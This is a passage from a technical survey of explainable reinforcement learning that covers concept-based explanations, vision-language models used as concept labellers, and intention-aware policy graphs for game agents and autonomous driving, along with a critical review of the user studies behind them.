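The search begins with at most one concept per step and allows more only if necessary, which keeps the explanation short. If the guaranteed total does not exceed the cost of the plan even with the full list, the system again reports that the vocabulary is insufficient. However, the guarantee depends on the sample. If the system never tries a low-cost push from a pink cell, it will wrongly tell the user that no such push exists.

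### How sure the system is

A candidate can also survive the elimination search by luck. After sample 1 in the kitchen, "partner beside the agent" was still on the list, and a search that stopped there could have offered it as the reason. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore attach a probability to each explanation. Let p be the current probability that a concept is a precondition, and q the share of all states in which the concept is true. Each time the action works with the concept present, the probability rises to

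p / (p + q(1 − p))

The formula assumes that a concept which is not a precondition is present as often when the action works as it is in general. Suppose both remaining candidates start with a 50% probability of being a precondition, the soup is ready in 20% of states, and the partner is beside the agent in 60%. After sample 1, "soup ready" rises to 83% and "partner beside the agent" to only 63%. Seeing a rare concept raises its probability more because its presence is less likely to be a coincidence. After sample 3, "soup ready" reaches 96%.

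Classifiers also make mistakes, and overlooking a precondition in a state where the action works is especially harmful because the simple search then permanently removes the right answer. This happened with some of the less accurate classifiers for *Montezuma's Revenge*. The search ended with an empty list, even though the right word had been among the candidates. The researchers therefore used a version that lowers a candidate's probability each time the classifier reports it absent, and removes it only when the probability falls below 1%. If a concept is true in half of all states and its classifier is wrong 1% of the time, one report of absence cuts the probability from 50% to about 2%, so the candidate stays. A second report in a row cuts it to 0.04%, and the search removes the candidate.

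The final probability can be misleadingly low. In the tests, the system gave the correct explanation a probability of only about 50% for three of the four *Montezuma's Revenge* foils, against 86% for the fourth and over 99% for Sokoban. Those three explanations depended on very common concepts, whose presence adds little to the probability. The system had already eliminated every rival, but this didn't raise the probability of the correct explanation because the formula scores each concept separately. A designer who required a probability of at least 90% would have suppressed the correct explanation for all four *Montezuma's Revenge* foils.

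### Who supplied the words, and who read them

The researchers wrote the concepts for *Montezuma's Revenge* themselves, but for Sokoban they asked students who didn't know the research. Six students played a variant with a switch that reduces the penalty for pushing, and described 25 different concepts they thought mattered. Seven others played the variant with pink cells and described 38. The researchers merged duplicates, dropped descriptions of strategies and a few concepts they couldn't understand, and kept those that came up often enough in the game, which left 18 for the switch variant and 32 for the pink-cell variant. Both lists included the concept that mattered, "switch on" for the first and "on a pink cell" for the second. The search found the expected explanation in every test.

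The students supplied the words, but the researchers wrote the scripts that picked out example states for each concept. The classifiers agreed with these scripts more than 99% of the time. This figure measures how well the classifiers learned the researchers' reading of each description, which may not have been what the student meant. There is little room for disagreement about "switch on", but there would be plenty about a concept such as "box near the wall".

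Other students then judged the explanations. In the first study, each participant saw a plan, a foil and two explanations of why the foil was worse, and chose the more useful one. One was the concept explanation. The other named the action that failed and the state it failed in or, for foils that cost too much, listed the cost of each step. Although the concept explanation was longer, participants preferred it in 19 of 20 cases where the foil failed and 16 of 20 where the foil cost too much.

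The second figure is uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives 14 of 20 instead. The average completeness rating for these explanations, 3.214 out of 5, is possible with 14 whole-number ratings but not with 16, which suggests that the appendix is right. If people had no preference, 14 or more of the 20 would still choose the concept explanations about 6% of the time, and 16 or more would do so about 0.6% of the time. The preference for concept explanations is therefore well supported for failures but only weakly supported for costs. Even for failures, the average completeness rating was only about 3.5 out of 5, and some participants wanted to know more, such as which actions would have worked.

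The second study measured task performance. Participants played a version of Sokoban in which pushing the box fails unless the switch is on. After a failed push, one group read a concept explanation, which named the missing condition. The other group saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the screen an AI player would attend to. The highlighted area always included the switch. On average, players with concept explanations took about 44 seconds and 36 steps to finish, while players with saliency maps took about 134 seconds and 53 steps.

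A few people may account for much of the very large difference in time. The researchers asked players to finish within three minutes, but times in the saliency group varied so widely that some must have gone well over. The difference in steps is smaller and probably more reliable. The study also had no group without explanations, so we can't separate the help the words gave from any confusion the maps caused.

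The researchers discarded 12 of the 60 responses because the participants didn't report looking at the explanation. The results therefore apply to people who pay attention to explanations, but in ordinary use an explanation that people ignore has failed. Discarding participants after they have played can also leave two groups that differ in more than the explanation they saw.

The paper describes its participants as graduate students, although the appendix mentions undergraduates in the cost group. They were non-experts in the task, but half of those in the first study had taken an AI class, and 23 in the second reported some knowledge of AI. All were probably more used to formal conditions than most people are. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how an older person with a household robot would manage.

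Nobody in either study read explanations in words they had supplied, because different people named the concepts and judged them. In the second study, the researchers created a shared code by first teaching participants five concepts and quizzing them. The result supports using symbols over highlighting, at least when the question is which condition was missing, but it doesn't show that a user's own words work better than a designer's.

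### An agent that repeats its instructor

An agent can also learn words from someone teaching it. *Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fukuchi, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that learns to land a rocket on the moon while receiving instructions such as "fall to the left", and later reuses these instructions to tell people what it is about to do. The agent works out what the instructions mean, without being given definitions, by assuming that it was more likely to be following them in the episodes where it scored well.

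The procedure takes the best episodes and records how the rocket's position and motion changed over the 60 time steps after each instruction. It sorts these changes into eight groups of similar movements. Left counts as −1, straight down as 0 and right as 1. Each group's label is the average of the instructions that came with it, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If three "left" instructions and one "straight down" came with a group, its average would be −0.75. To explain itself, the agent simulates its next 60 steps, finds the group that the movement belongs to and displays that group's label. It can therefore express degrees of left and right that the instructor never used.

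Fukuchi and colleagues tested this on nine male students aged 21 to 28, none of whom had played the game. They watched the start of 20 landings and predicted where the rocket would come down. Five of them saw the agent's explanations and four did not. The two groups differed significantly on only two landings. In one, the rocket fell in a straight line at first and then swung far to the right. The explanation had pointed to the right, and the students who saw it made better predictions.

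In the other case, the explanation misled the students. The rocket drifted gently to the left, but the agent had ended up with several labels for rightward movement and few for leftward movement, so the closest label it had was near zero. The students took this to mean "straight down", which is what zero had meant as an instruction, and they predicted worse than the students who had no explanation.

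This is a clear example of a mismatch in reference, but it is poor evidence about whether such explanations help in general. Twenty comparisons at the usual 5% level will produce one significant difference on average by chance, and this study found two, in opposite directions. The instructions also came from a simple rule based on the rocket's position, not from the students or any other person.

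### Vision-language models as labellers

Both projects date from before AI models could reliably identify what an image shows. *Bridging the Gap* used scripts to find examples. This works in a game, where a program can look up the position of the box, but there is no such record of whether a real microwave contains bread. Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can now answer such questions without hand-labelled examples.

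*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) teaches concepts to a robot arm that puts away groceries, heats bread and makes drinks. A language model proposes yes-or-no concepts for each task, and the researchers remove those that are ambiguous, redundant or impossible to see. GPT-5.1 then marks each concept as true or false in images from the robot's camera. A small network learns to reproduce these labels, so the robot doesn't need GPT-5.1 while it works. A decision tree chooses the next skill, such as "open the microwave", by checking a few concepts in turn.

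*Bridging the Gap* used the concepts only to explain decisions the agent had made in some other way. Here the robot uses the concepts to make the decision, so the path through the tree accurately records how it chose. The robot also did better than when a vision-language model chose the skills directly. When pouring a cola and storing the milk, it made 95% of its choices before its first mistake, compared with 20% with the vision-language model. For making coffee, the hardest task, the figures were 37% and 5%.

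The record also helps explain the robot's mistakes. In one case, the robot chose to open the microwave although the bread was already inside. The tree showed that the concept "bread inside microwave" had a value of 0.555, just under the cut-off of 0.578. When the researchers changed this value to 1, the robot correctly chose to close the door. Anyone could follow the explanation that the robot opened the microwave because it took the bread to be outside.

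But the tree sets the cut-offs. For "cabinet door open", the tree in another task used 0.29, so a value of 0.4 would count as true for the cabinet and false for the bread. As with "sugar_high", the explainee may not be able to guess the cut-off from a familiar name. Wen and colleagues also train the concept values partly to help predict the correct skill, and they warn that too much of this can "over-distort the concept space". A value can then carry information about what the robot should do next, as well as what its name suggests.

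The reliability of the labels depends on the model and the question. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, a much older model, in five simple games. GPT-4o's labels were wrong 13% and 30% of the time in two grid-world games, where agents trained on them still earned over 80% of the best possible reward. In the Atari games Boxing and Pong, the error rates were 82% and 87%. The Atari concepts were mostly exact positions with hundreds of possible values, so these error rates are weak evidence about yes-or-no questions. The paper's more lasting result is a method that needs fewer labels. An earlier method used between 1 and 15 million per game. *LICORICE* needed 300 to 500 in three of the games and at most 5,000 in the others, because it chose the states on which its classifiers disagreed most.

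Results have been better for yes-or-no questions about real robots. In *SkillWrapper* (2025), a vision-language model judged predicates with 86.7% accuracy on one robot and 98.5% on another. On the first robot, two closely related predicates, "gripper empty" and "holding", caused all the planning failures. A model can therefore have a high average accuracy and still be unreliable on the words that matter most.

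Errors at this rate would be a serious problem for the elimination search. If a classifier overlooks the true precondition 13% of the time, the simple version of the search has a 75% chance of eliminating the right answer over ten successful samples, compared with 10% for a classifier that overlooks it 1% of the time. Wen and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to answer "false" whenever it was unsure, which would make this worse. That instruction is sensible for avoiding false positives, but the search treats every "false" as evidence against a candidate. The benchmark *ViPlan* (2025) handles the ambiguity differently. When an action that the model had judged possible fails, the next prompt warns the model that one or more of its earlier answers were probably wrong.

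Automatic labelling has also made it easier to leave the user out. In *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), a vision-language model chooses the concepts and writes the code that detects them. For a skiing game, it picked the horizontal positions of the next gate's two poles, the position of the nearest tree and the skier's sideways speed. These are understandable, but a player might prefer "heading for the gate". Wen and colleagues' list includes "round orange object on counter", which most people would call an orange. *ConditionNET* (2025) stays closer to the user's language. It takes an action described in ordinary words and learns to judge from an image whether the action's precondition is met, so non-experts don't have to write formal conditions. However, when the precondition is not met, the user doesn't learn which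 fact is missing.

A vision-language model has learned how people in general use words, which is probably good enough for "door open". But it needs examples from a particular user to determine what that user counts as "nearly full" or "too close". *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small number of examples may be enough. The method combines a model's labels with an expert's, and uses the similarity between images to extend the expert's judgements to images the expert never saw. Labelling as little as 1% of the data by hand gave more accurate concepts than the model's labels alone. The hand labels represent an expert's judgement, but the procedure doesn't require expertise. A user could supply both a phrase and its meaning by marking a few dozen images as "too close" or "not too close". The students who described Sokoban never had the chance to define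 their phrases this way.

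## Policy graphs: describing behaviour in a code the explainee can read

The method in *Bridging the Gap* answers one question at a time and needs a simulator to try out actions. A policy graph needs only a record of what the agent did, so someone can build one without ever seeing the agent's program. The graph describes each recorded situation with predicates the explainee can read, and shows how often the agent took each action there and how often each outcome followed.

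### Building a graph by counting

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues build a policy graph as follows:

1. Watch the agent and record each state, the action it took there and the state that followed. Keep as much detail as possible, since the predicates may change later.
2. Choose predicates. A function called the discretiser turns each recorded state into the list of predicates that hold in it. This list is an abstract state, and many recorded states may share it.
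3. For each abstract state s, count how often the agent took each action a and which abstract state s′ came next.

The counts give the two quantities that the graph stores:

P(s′, a | s) = (times the agent did a in s and arrived in s′) / (times it was in s)

P(s) = (times it was in s) / (all observations)

Here is an invented example from the Overcooked kitchen, based on 1,000 observations. In the other 730, the agent was elsewhere.

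| Abstract state | Times seen | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Dish: holds a dish, faces a pot of finished soup | 100 | Took the soup 80 times, put the dish down and left 20 times |
| Soup: holds soup, not yet at the serving counter | 100 | Reached the counter 70 times, stayed put behind its partner 20 times, put the soup down and left 10 times |
| Counter: holds soup, faces the serving counter | 70 | Delivered it 63 times, left 7 times |

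In the graph, each abstract state is a point and each observed change is an arrow labelled with its action and probability. The graph assumes that what happens next depends only on the current abstract state. If the agent puts its dish down only after a long wait, the graph cannot show this, because no predicate records waiting.

The predicates supply the words for any explanation drawn from the graph. They also determine which situations the graph treats as the same, so a missing predicate does more harm than a missing word usually does. For example, the agent steps back for its partner in the narrow passage. Without a predicate for the partner's position, the graph would treat a clear passage and a blocked one as the same situation, and would show the agent sometimes advancing and sometimes retreating for no apparent reason.

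### From hand-written predicates to automatic grouping

In 2017, Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah used hand-written predicates in this way to let robots answer questions about their own control programs. A person could ask when the robot does something, why it did something, or what it will do in a given situation. A typical answer gave the conditions for an action but not its purpose, for example that the robot moves north when it is south of a delivery area and has the part.

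Others tried to let a program find the groups of states. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, first sort the recorded steps by the action the agent took. They then split each group on whichever yes-or-no feature makes the most difference to the agent's own estimate of its future reward. For one feature, the difference is

importance = |q₁ − q₀| × √(p₁p₀)

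where q₁ and q₀ are the average estimates when the feature is true and false, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of states in which it is true and false. If a pot is full in half of the states, and the estimate averages 12 when it is full and 8 when it is not, the importance is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The splitting stops when no feature has much importance left.

This saves someone from deciding which situations belong together, but it requires the agent's policy and reward estimates, so observing the agent is not enough. The resulting graph also labels its points with identifiers instead of descriptions, so a reader can follow the arrows without learning what situation each point represents.

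*CAPS* (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022) groups fewer than 500 recorded steps by similarity, again using the agent's reward estimates, and then labels each group with predicates supplied by the user. Because the labels are added after the grouping, a poor vocabulary makes the graph harder to read but no less accurate. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues were referring to this kind of automatic grouping when they warned about labels such as "sugar_high", but CAPS uses the user's own words.

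The labels still do not fit exactly, because CAPS includes a predicate if it holds in a large enough share of a group's states, even if it is false in the others. Hayes and Shah's method required a predicate to hold in every state, so with varied data it sometimes produced no explanation. This happened for one group of states in a game about balancing a pole on a cart. The CAPS label for that group included "cart is either moving left or right", which adds little information.

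McCalmone and colleagues tested their graphs on 120 crowd workers in North America who were not selected for knowledge of AI. The workers saw a scene from *Mountain Car*, a game in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Some also saw a graph. They picked the point that matched the scene, learned the right answer, and then said what the car would do next. The comparison included graphs made by Topin and Veloso's method and by a 2016 method from Tom Zahavy and colleagues, which adds pictures to the points on its graphs.

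| Graph shown | Responses | Right point | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |

The paper's abstract gives 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, but those figures cover only the 20 responses in each group that people spent longest on. The difference is large with or without this restriction, but it probably comes mostly from the words in the CAPS graph, since neither rival graph had any. We therefore can't tell from the study whether CAPS groups states better.

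The arrows in a CAPS graph name the agent's next action, so the action question was also partly a reading test. It was a fair test of whether people could use the graph, but not of whether they understood why the car rolls backwards. The researchers had picked a game in which the sensible-looking move is wrong, and only one of the 33 people without a graph chose the right action. Random guessing among the three actions would have produced about 11 correct answers.

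*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) extends CAPS to answer "why not?" questions by showing how long the agent would take to reach its goal from each group of states and how likely it would be to fail. After asking three such questions, at least 68.2% of users rated themselves more confident that they understood the agent.

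### What a richer vocabulary costs

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues returned to predicates chosen in advance, which keeps the method independent of the agent's internals. The designer must then decide how many to use. One more yes-or-no predicate can double the number of abstract states, which halves the average number of observations for each. With too few observations, the probabilities are unreliable, and the situations that most need explaining are often the rarest. A program can fall back on the most similar recorded state, usually the one that differs in the fewest predicates, but it then describes a different situation.

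The researchers compared four descriptions of the Overcooked kitchen. The basic one covers what the agent holds, the state of each pot, and the next action needed to reach each kind of item, such as "go left for an onion". The others add what the partner is holding, the direction in which the partner stands, or both. In theory, the fullest description of a kitchen with one pot has almost four million combinations of values. Most are impossible because the agent's position determines many of the values at once, but the researchers had at most 600,000 steps to count, from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps each.

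They used entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, to compare the descriptions. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Action entropy measures how unsure a reader of the graph would be about the agent's next action:

H_a(s) = −Σ P(a | s) log₂ P(a | s), summed over the actions a

World entropy is the uncertainty that remains about the next abstract state once the action is known. Both measures are averaged over the graph, with each state weighted by how often it occurs. In a further test, a copy of the agent plays using only the graph, choosing each action with the probability the graph gives it. If the copy scores much worse than the original, the graph has left out something the agent relies on.

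The table gives the results in Simple, a cramped kitchen with one pot, for an agent that learned to cook alongside a model of human players. The pair averaged 251 points.

| Description | Action entropy | World entropy | Points lost by the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.46 | 0.52 | 61 |
| Basic, plus what the partner holds | 1.41 | 0.74 | 35 |
| Basic, plus the partner's direction | 1.38 | 0.72 | 25 |
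| All of these | 1.31 | 0.90 | 7 |

As the description grows, the agent's actions become slightly easier to predict. Their entropy falls from 1.46 to 1.31 bits, equivalent to choosing among 2.5 equally likely actions instead of 2.8. The next state becomes harder to predict because it contains more detail. Total entropy rises from 1.98 to 2.21 bits, so a designer who only minimised it would choose the basic description, even though its copy plays worst.

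The partner's direction mattered even more in Random 0, where a counter separates the cooks. A copy of the agent trained with the human model scored zero under both descriptions that omitted the direction, compared with 108 points for the original pair. The copy did as well as the original under both descriptions that included it. Action entropy barely differed, at 1.57 bits for the better of the two descriptions without the direction and 1.65 for one of those with it.

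### When the more predictable graph is the worse one

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use a traffic-light example to show how entropy can mislead. At each step the light is yellow with probability 50%, red with 45% and green with 5%, whatever the agent does. The agent earns a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red. It has learned to go up on green, go left on yellow, and pick left, down or right at random on red.

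If a graph has room for only one predicate, "the light is green" is more useful than "the light is red", because it identifies the one situation in which the agent goes up. "The light is red" is false for both green and yellow, so it can't distinguish them.

With "green", the agent is perfectly predictable when the predicate is true. When it is false, which is 95% of the time, the agent goes left 68% of the time, down 16%, and right 16%, for an entropy of 1.22 bits. The average entropy is 0.95 × 1.22, or about 1.15 bits.

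With "red", the predicate is true 45% of the time, and the agent then chooses evenly among three actions, which gives an entropy of 1.58 bits. When the predicate is false, the other 55% of the time, the agent goes left with probability 91% and up with probability 9%, which gives 0.44 bits. The weighted average is about 0.95 bits.

Entropy therefore favours "red". (The paper gives 0.89 and 0.71 rather than 1.15 and 0.95, but the order is the same.) The useful predicate scores worse because it gives no information about the agent's random choices on red, which are frequent but don't matter. A reader of the "red" graph would learn that the agent occasionally goes up when the light isn't red, but not that green is the reason.

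The measure requires someone to specify which decisions matter. If an observer guesses that the agent wants to go up on green, they can confirm it with the "green" graph, which shows that the agent goes up in 100% of the states where the light is green. In the "red" graph, the closest description is "not red", where the agent goes up only 9% of the time.

### Desires and intentions

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call a guess of this kind a desire. It consists of a set of abstract states S_d and an action a_d that the observer thinks the agent wants to take in those states. The desire to deliver soup, for example, is to interact when holding soup and facing the serving counter. The observer proposes the desire, so it is already in terms they understand, and the graph is then used to test it.

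The simplest test measures how often the agent is in S_d and how often it takes a_d when it is. In one kitchen layout, the agent trained with the human model averaged a respectable 102 points with its partner. The test showed that this agent was never in a position to fulfil any of the proposed desires, because it had learned nothing useful and its partner was doing all the work.

But an agent spends most of its time on the way to something, and this test only covers the moment of arrival. An intention extends the desire backwards. The intention value I_d(s) is the probability that an agent now in state s will go on to fulfil the desire d:

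I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path)

The sum runs over all paths from s to a state in S_d that don't fulfil the desire on the way. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

In the invented kitchen graph, take the desire to deliver soup and count every departure as a failure. The value for "counter" is 63/70 = 0.9. From "soup", the agent can go straight to the counter, or wait behind its partner for one step, two steps or more before going:

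I(soup) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2² × 0.7 × 0.9 + … = 0.63 / 0.8 ≈ 0.79

From "dish", the agent first has to take the soup, so I(dish) = 0.8 × 0.79 ≈ 0.63.

If the departures were not failures, the sum would be close to 1 for nearly every state, because an agent that keeps delivering soup will eventually deliver some from almost anywhere. In practice, the program works backwards from S_d and drops any contribution below a cut-off, usually 0.0001. The Overcooked graphs have about 2 bits of uncertainty per step, so a typical seven-step path already has a probability below 0.0001. More predictable paths stay above the cut-off for more steps, but an intention is in effect a forecast about the near future, and a different cut-off would change it.

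A value of 0.1 would be a poor reason to say that the agent intends anything. The explainee therefore sets a commitment threshold C, and the system attributes an intention only in states where I_d(s) is at least C. Two scores summarise the result:

- The interpretability score is the share of time the agent spends in states with an attributed intention: the sum of P(s) over those states.
- The reliability score is the average intention value in those states, weighted by P(s). It estimates how often an attributed intention will be fulfilled.

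With C = 0.5, all three states in the example qualify. The agent is in one of them 27% of the time (the interpretability score), and their average value is 76% (the reliability score). Raising C to 0.7, as a cautious explainee would, removes "dish". The interpretability score then falls to 17% and the reliability score rises to 83%, so the explainee gets fewer explanations but can rely on them more.

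### The scores for the Overcooked agents

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues proposed three goals for their agents: the "start cooking" and "cook" goals described earlier, and delivering soup. The best result, with C = 0.5 and the basic description, came from an agent in Random 0 that had trained with another AI agent. It had an attributed intention 77% of the time, and according to the graph, those intentions had a 91% probability of being fulfilled.

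Other agents scored far lower, for reasons that had little to do with how understandable they were. The 77% agent's partner scored zero because it could not reach the pots or the serving counter, and nobody had listed its actual job, passing onions and dishes across, as a desire. In Simple, the agents that specialised in delivery had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time and otherwise seemed idle. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent trained with the human model spent 80% of its time in Random 0 waiting for onions. Attributing an intention to it would have been wrong for much of that time, so a low score can be accurate.

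The interpretability score therefore depends heavily on the list of desires. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues see no drawback in adding more, but a vague desire can raise the score without explaining anything. If "to move" were on the list, the agent would have an intention almost all the time. The score also measures only the share of time for which the system can offer an explanation, and nobody in these experiments read the explanations.

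The reliability score has a different weakness. It averages the graph's own forecasts, so it carries over any error caused by merging states that the agent treats differently. In Random 0, leaving out the partner's direction made a copy of one agent useless, but that agent's intention scores differed little across the four descriptions. The 77% agent is a safer case, since its copy lost only about 20 of the pair's 395 points. A designer should check the copy's performance before trusting either score.

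### Putting questions to the graph

An explainee can ask a graph with intentions three kinds of question. (Adrian Tormos and others on the team have released the software as a Python library, described by Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, in *pgeon applied to Overcooked-AI to explain agents' behaviour*.)

The question "What do you intend to do?" returns every intention whose value in the current state is at or above the threshold, along with that value. In the invented graph, an agent holding a dish in front of the soup would answer "deliver soup (0.63)".

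To answer "Why are you doing this?", the program compares the agent's intention before and after the action. Taking the soup raises the intention to deliver from 0.63 to 0.79, so the action serves that desire. If an action lowers an intention on average, the program checks whether it could still raise it as a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket. If no intention meets either test, the program treats the action as unintentional.

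The answer to "How will you do it?" is a plan. One way to build the plan is to always choose the next state with the highest intention value, which gives the most favourable route. Another is to sample possible futures, including those in which the agent gives up.

The project page of HPAI-BSC, the researchers' group at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, illustrates these questions with a cook making pasta. When asked why it is filling a pot with water, the cook replies, "I need it to boil water." The real output is harder to read. When the agent trained with the human model was about to take soup from the pot, the answer to "why?" generated from the graph started with "I want to do Interact for the purpose of furthering desire_to_service" and gave the reason as "a 0.99 probability of an expected increase of 0.01".

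A player who knew that "service" means delivering could work out the first part. The second part is no more useful to a player than the Q-values described earlier. It also suggests that the action makes almost no difference, but nobody can deliver soup without taking it out of the pot.

The main part of the answer to "how?" is better. The plan is to interact, go right, go down and interact again, which anyone who knows the game can follow. But the answer also lists 20 changes to the predicates, including the new directions to the nearest onion and that somebody has put an onion in the pot. An explainer following Grice's maxim of Quantity would leave out nearly all of these changes.

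The names of the pot states are worse than the clutter because they mislead in the same way as "start cooking". In the 2025 version, "Cooking" means the pot holds one or two onions, and "Waiting" means the soup is cooking.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found the most interesting explanation themselves, by studying the graph. In one state, the agent stood in front of finished soup with a dish in its hand, but its intention to deliver was only 0.505. The partner was close to the dishes and might be picking one up. A partner left holding a dish stops cooking, so the agent often let the partner make the delivery instead. A player would probably like to know this, but the printed plan leaves it out because it follows only the most favourable route.

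Policy graphs also handle foils poorly. To answer "why didn't you go left?", the program can compare the reasons for going left with the reasons for what the agent did, but only if the agent has gone left in that state before. *Bridging the Gap* could test an action the agent had never taken, because it used a simulator.

### Explaining a car's driving

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method outside games, to 830 drives from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving. Each drive lasts about 20 seconds, with two snapshots per second. Eleven predicates describe the car's speed, steering, lane position and next turn, and what is ahead of it, such as pedestrians, crosswalks and stop signs. The desires include safe ones, such as stopping for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and unsafe ones, such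 as ignoring a stop sign.

With C = 0.5, the car had an attributed intention 75.7% of the time, with a 92.0% probability of fulfilment. The desire to keep to the lane accounts for most of this. It applies whenever the car is moving forward in its lane with no turn planned, and going straight, accelerating and braking all fulfil it, which leaves little else the car could do. More informative intentions were rare. The car had an attributed intention to stop for pedestrians at a crosswalk 1.0% of the time, with an 83.6% probability of fulfilment.

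"Ignore stop sign", an intention the car had 3.2% of the time, needs even more careful reading. The desires to respect and to ignore a stop sign apply in the same situations. Braking or stopping near the sign fulfils the first, and any other action fulfils the second, so a car that rolls towards the sign for half a second and then brakes has fulfilled both. A regulator who read "ignore stop sign" in the ordinary sense would wrongly accuse this car of disregarding the sign.

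The traffic-light problem also appeared in real data. The nuScenes map records where traffic lights are but not their colour, so the predicate indicates only that one is nearby. Montese and colleagues treated every light as red, and the graph predicts that the car will not slow down for 16.4% of the lights at which it has an attributed intention to stop. They suggest that most of these were green.

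They also questioned the graph about a scene where another car cut in without signalling and the recorded car braked almost to a halt. Asked why the car would brake, the system answered, "For the purpose of furthering Lane Change (to lf)", citing a 20% chance of raising that intention by 0.008. Anyone watching would say the car braked to avoid a crash, but the list of desires did not include that, so the system gave the best match it had. Requiring a minimum increase in intention would have let the system answer that braking served none of the listed desires, much as *Bridging the Gap* reports when its list of concepts is insufficient.

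Montese returned to this scene in 2026 with a much better answer, that the car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions. She gives this as an example of a possible explanation, but to produce it, someone would first have to add avoiding collisions to the list.

The same scene did reveal a mistake in the data. The car's intention to move left appeared later in the graph than the manoeuvre did in the recording, and Montese and colleagues traced the delay to a lane divider missing from the map. The method was useful here, but finding the mistake took experts who could compare the graph with the recording and the map. The researchers leave a study of how the explanations affect non-experts' trust to future work.

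### Wanting a goal and being able to reach it

An intention value combines what the agent tends to choose with what its surroundings allow, so it can be high even for an agent with no goal. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues showed this by replacing one of the Overcooked agents with a program that chose its actions at random. Its reliability score was high because in a few states even random actions soon lead to a delivery. The program was in those states less than 0.1% of the time in Simple, so its interpretability score there was low. But a person who asked about one of those moments would still have been told that the program intended to deliver soup.

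Montese proposes separating the two with a second number, the potential intention. This is the highest intention value the agent could reach from a state if it were free to choose every action until it fulfilled the desire, while its surroundings still behaved as they did in the observations.

In the invented graph, the agent holding a dish in front of the soup has an intention value of 0.63. Its partner sometimes stood in the way, but this only caused delays. If the agent put down the dish and the soup by choice, it could have delivered every time by keeping hold of them, so its potential intention is 1 and its own choices account for the whole gap between 0.63 and 1. If the partner had been snatching the dish and the soup away instead, the potential intention would also be 0.63, and the agent would already be doing as well as it could.

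The intention value is the same in both cases, but a player would want to hear "it often changes its mind" in the first and "you keep taking its soup" in the second. Montese describes the idea as ongoing work and has not yet published measurements of it. Like everything else in a policy graph, the potential intention would depend on the agent's observed behaviour, since nobody can count the results of an action it never took.

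## Whether non-experts can close the gap by revising the description

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues argue that non-experts, meaning people who lack knowledge of the task, can choose good predicates and desires for a policy graph. Anyone can propose a description of the states, they write, though people who know the field will guess sooner which variables affect the agent's behaviour. Measurements such as the intention scores let non-experts "bridge the gap through more iterations of the process". If they are right, the person who needs the explanation can build the shared code, and no engineer has to guess which words that person would understand.

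### Finding where a description fails

The scores for a whole graph show how much of the agent's behaviour the graph leaves unexplained, but not where. The revision procedure therefore follows the agent through an episode, either real or simulated from the graph, and plots the intention value for each desire at every step. The person looks for long stretches in which no intention reaches the commitment threshold, and for intentions that fade or stay high for a long time without the agent fulfilling them. Each pattern has several possible causes.

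| What the plot shows | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No intention for a long stretch | The agent has a desire that nobody listed | Add the desire |
| No intention for a long stretch | The agent has no desire that it can act on | Examine the agent and its surroundings |
| An unfulfilled intention | A conflicting intention took priority | Add an order of priority |
| An unfulfilled intention | The description treats two different situations as one | Add a predicate that separates them |
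| An unfulfilled intention | The agent is pursuing an unlisted desire | Add the desire |
| An unfulfilled intention | The agent is behaving irrationally | Correct the agent |

The plot doesn't show which cause applies. The person has to go back to the original states and form a hypothesis.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on one episode with the agent trained alongside a model of human players. The episode takes place in Random 0, the kitchen where a counter separates the cooks. They track five desires: delivering soup and, for each of the two pots, starting to cook and adding another onion.

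Between steps 40 and 70, the agent had a high intention to add an onion to either pot and eventually used one of them. The researchers found no consistent order in its choice of pots and concluded that it chose at random.

Between steps 200 and 280, the agent had no intention. Both pots held soup, so the only useful task left was to deliver it, which required a dish. Only the agent's partner could pass dishes across, but it kept putting onions on the counter instead.

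From about step 300, the agent stood beside the serving counter holding soup, with an onion on the counter in front of it. It alternated between interacting with the onion's tile and turning away, and never delivered the soup. The graph contained no such state, although the researchers had built it from 1,500 episodes. They suspect the agent had learned to keep the counter clear, because onions get in the way of dishes, and had never before held soup while an onion lay there.

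These diagnoses require different kinds of knowledge. Anyone who plays the game could work out that the agent was waiting for a dish. Explaining the last stretch requires knowing something about AI, namely that a trained policy can behave strangely in situations that didn't occur in training.

The run produced useful hypotheses about the agent. It doesn't support the claim about non-experts, because the researchers ran it themselves, on their own graph of a game they knew well. After the diagnosis, they could have added a desire to fetch a dish or a predicate for onions on the counter, but they report no revised graph or improved scores.

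### What has to be true for the claim to hold

More rounds can make up for missing expertise only under certain conditions:

1. The recordings contain whatever the agent responds to.
2. The measurements improve when the description improves, and not otherwise.
3. The person can think of the right change within a reasonable number of rounds.
4. Someone, or some program, can turn the change into code.

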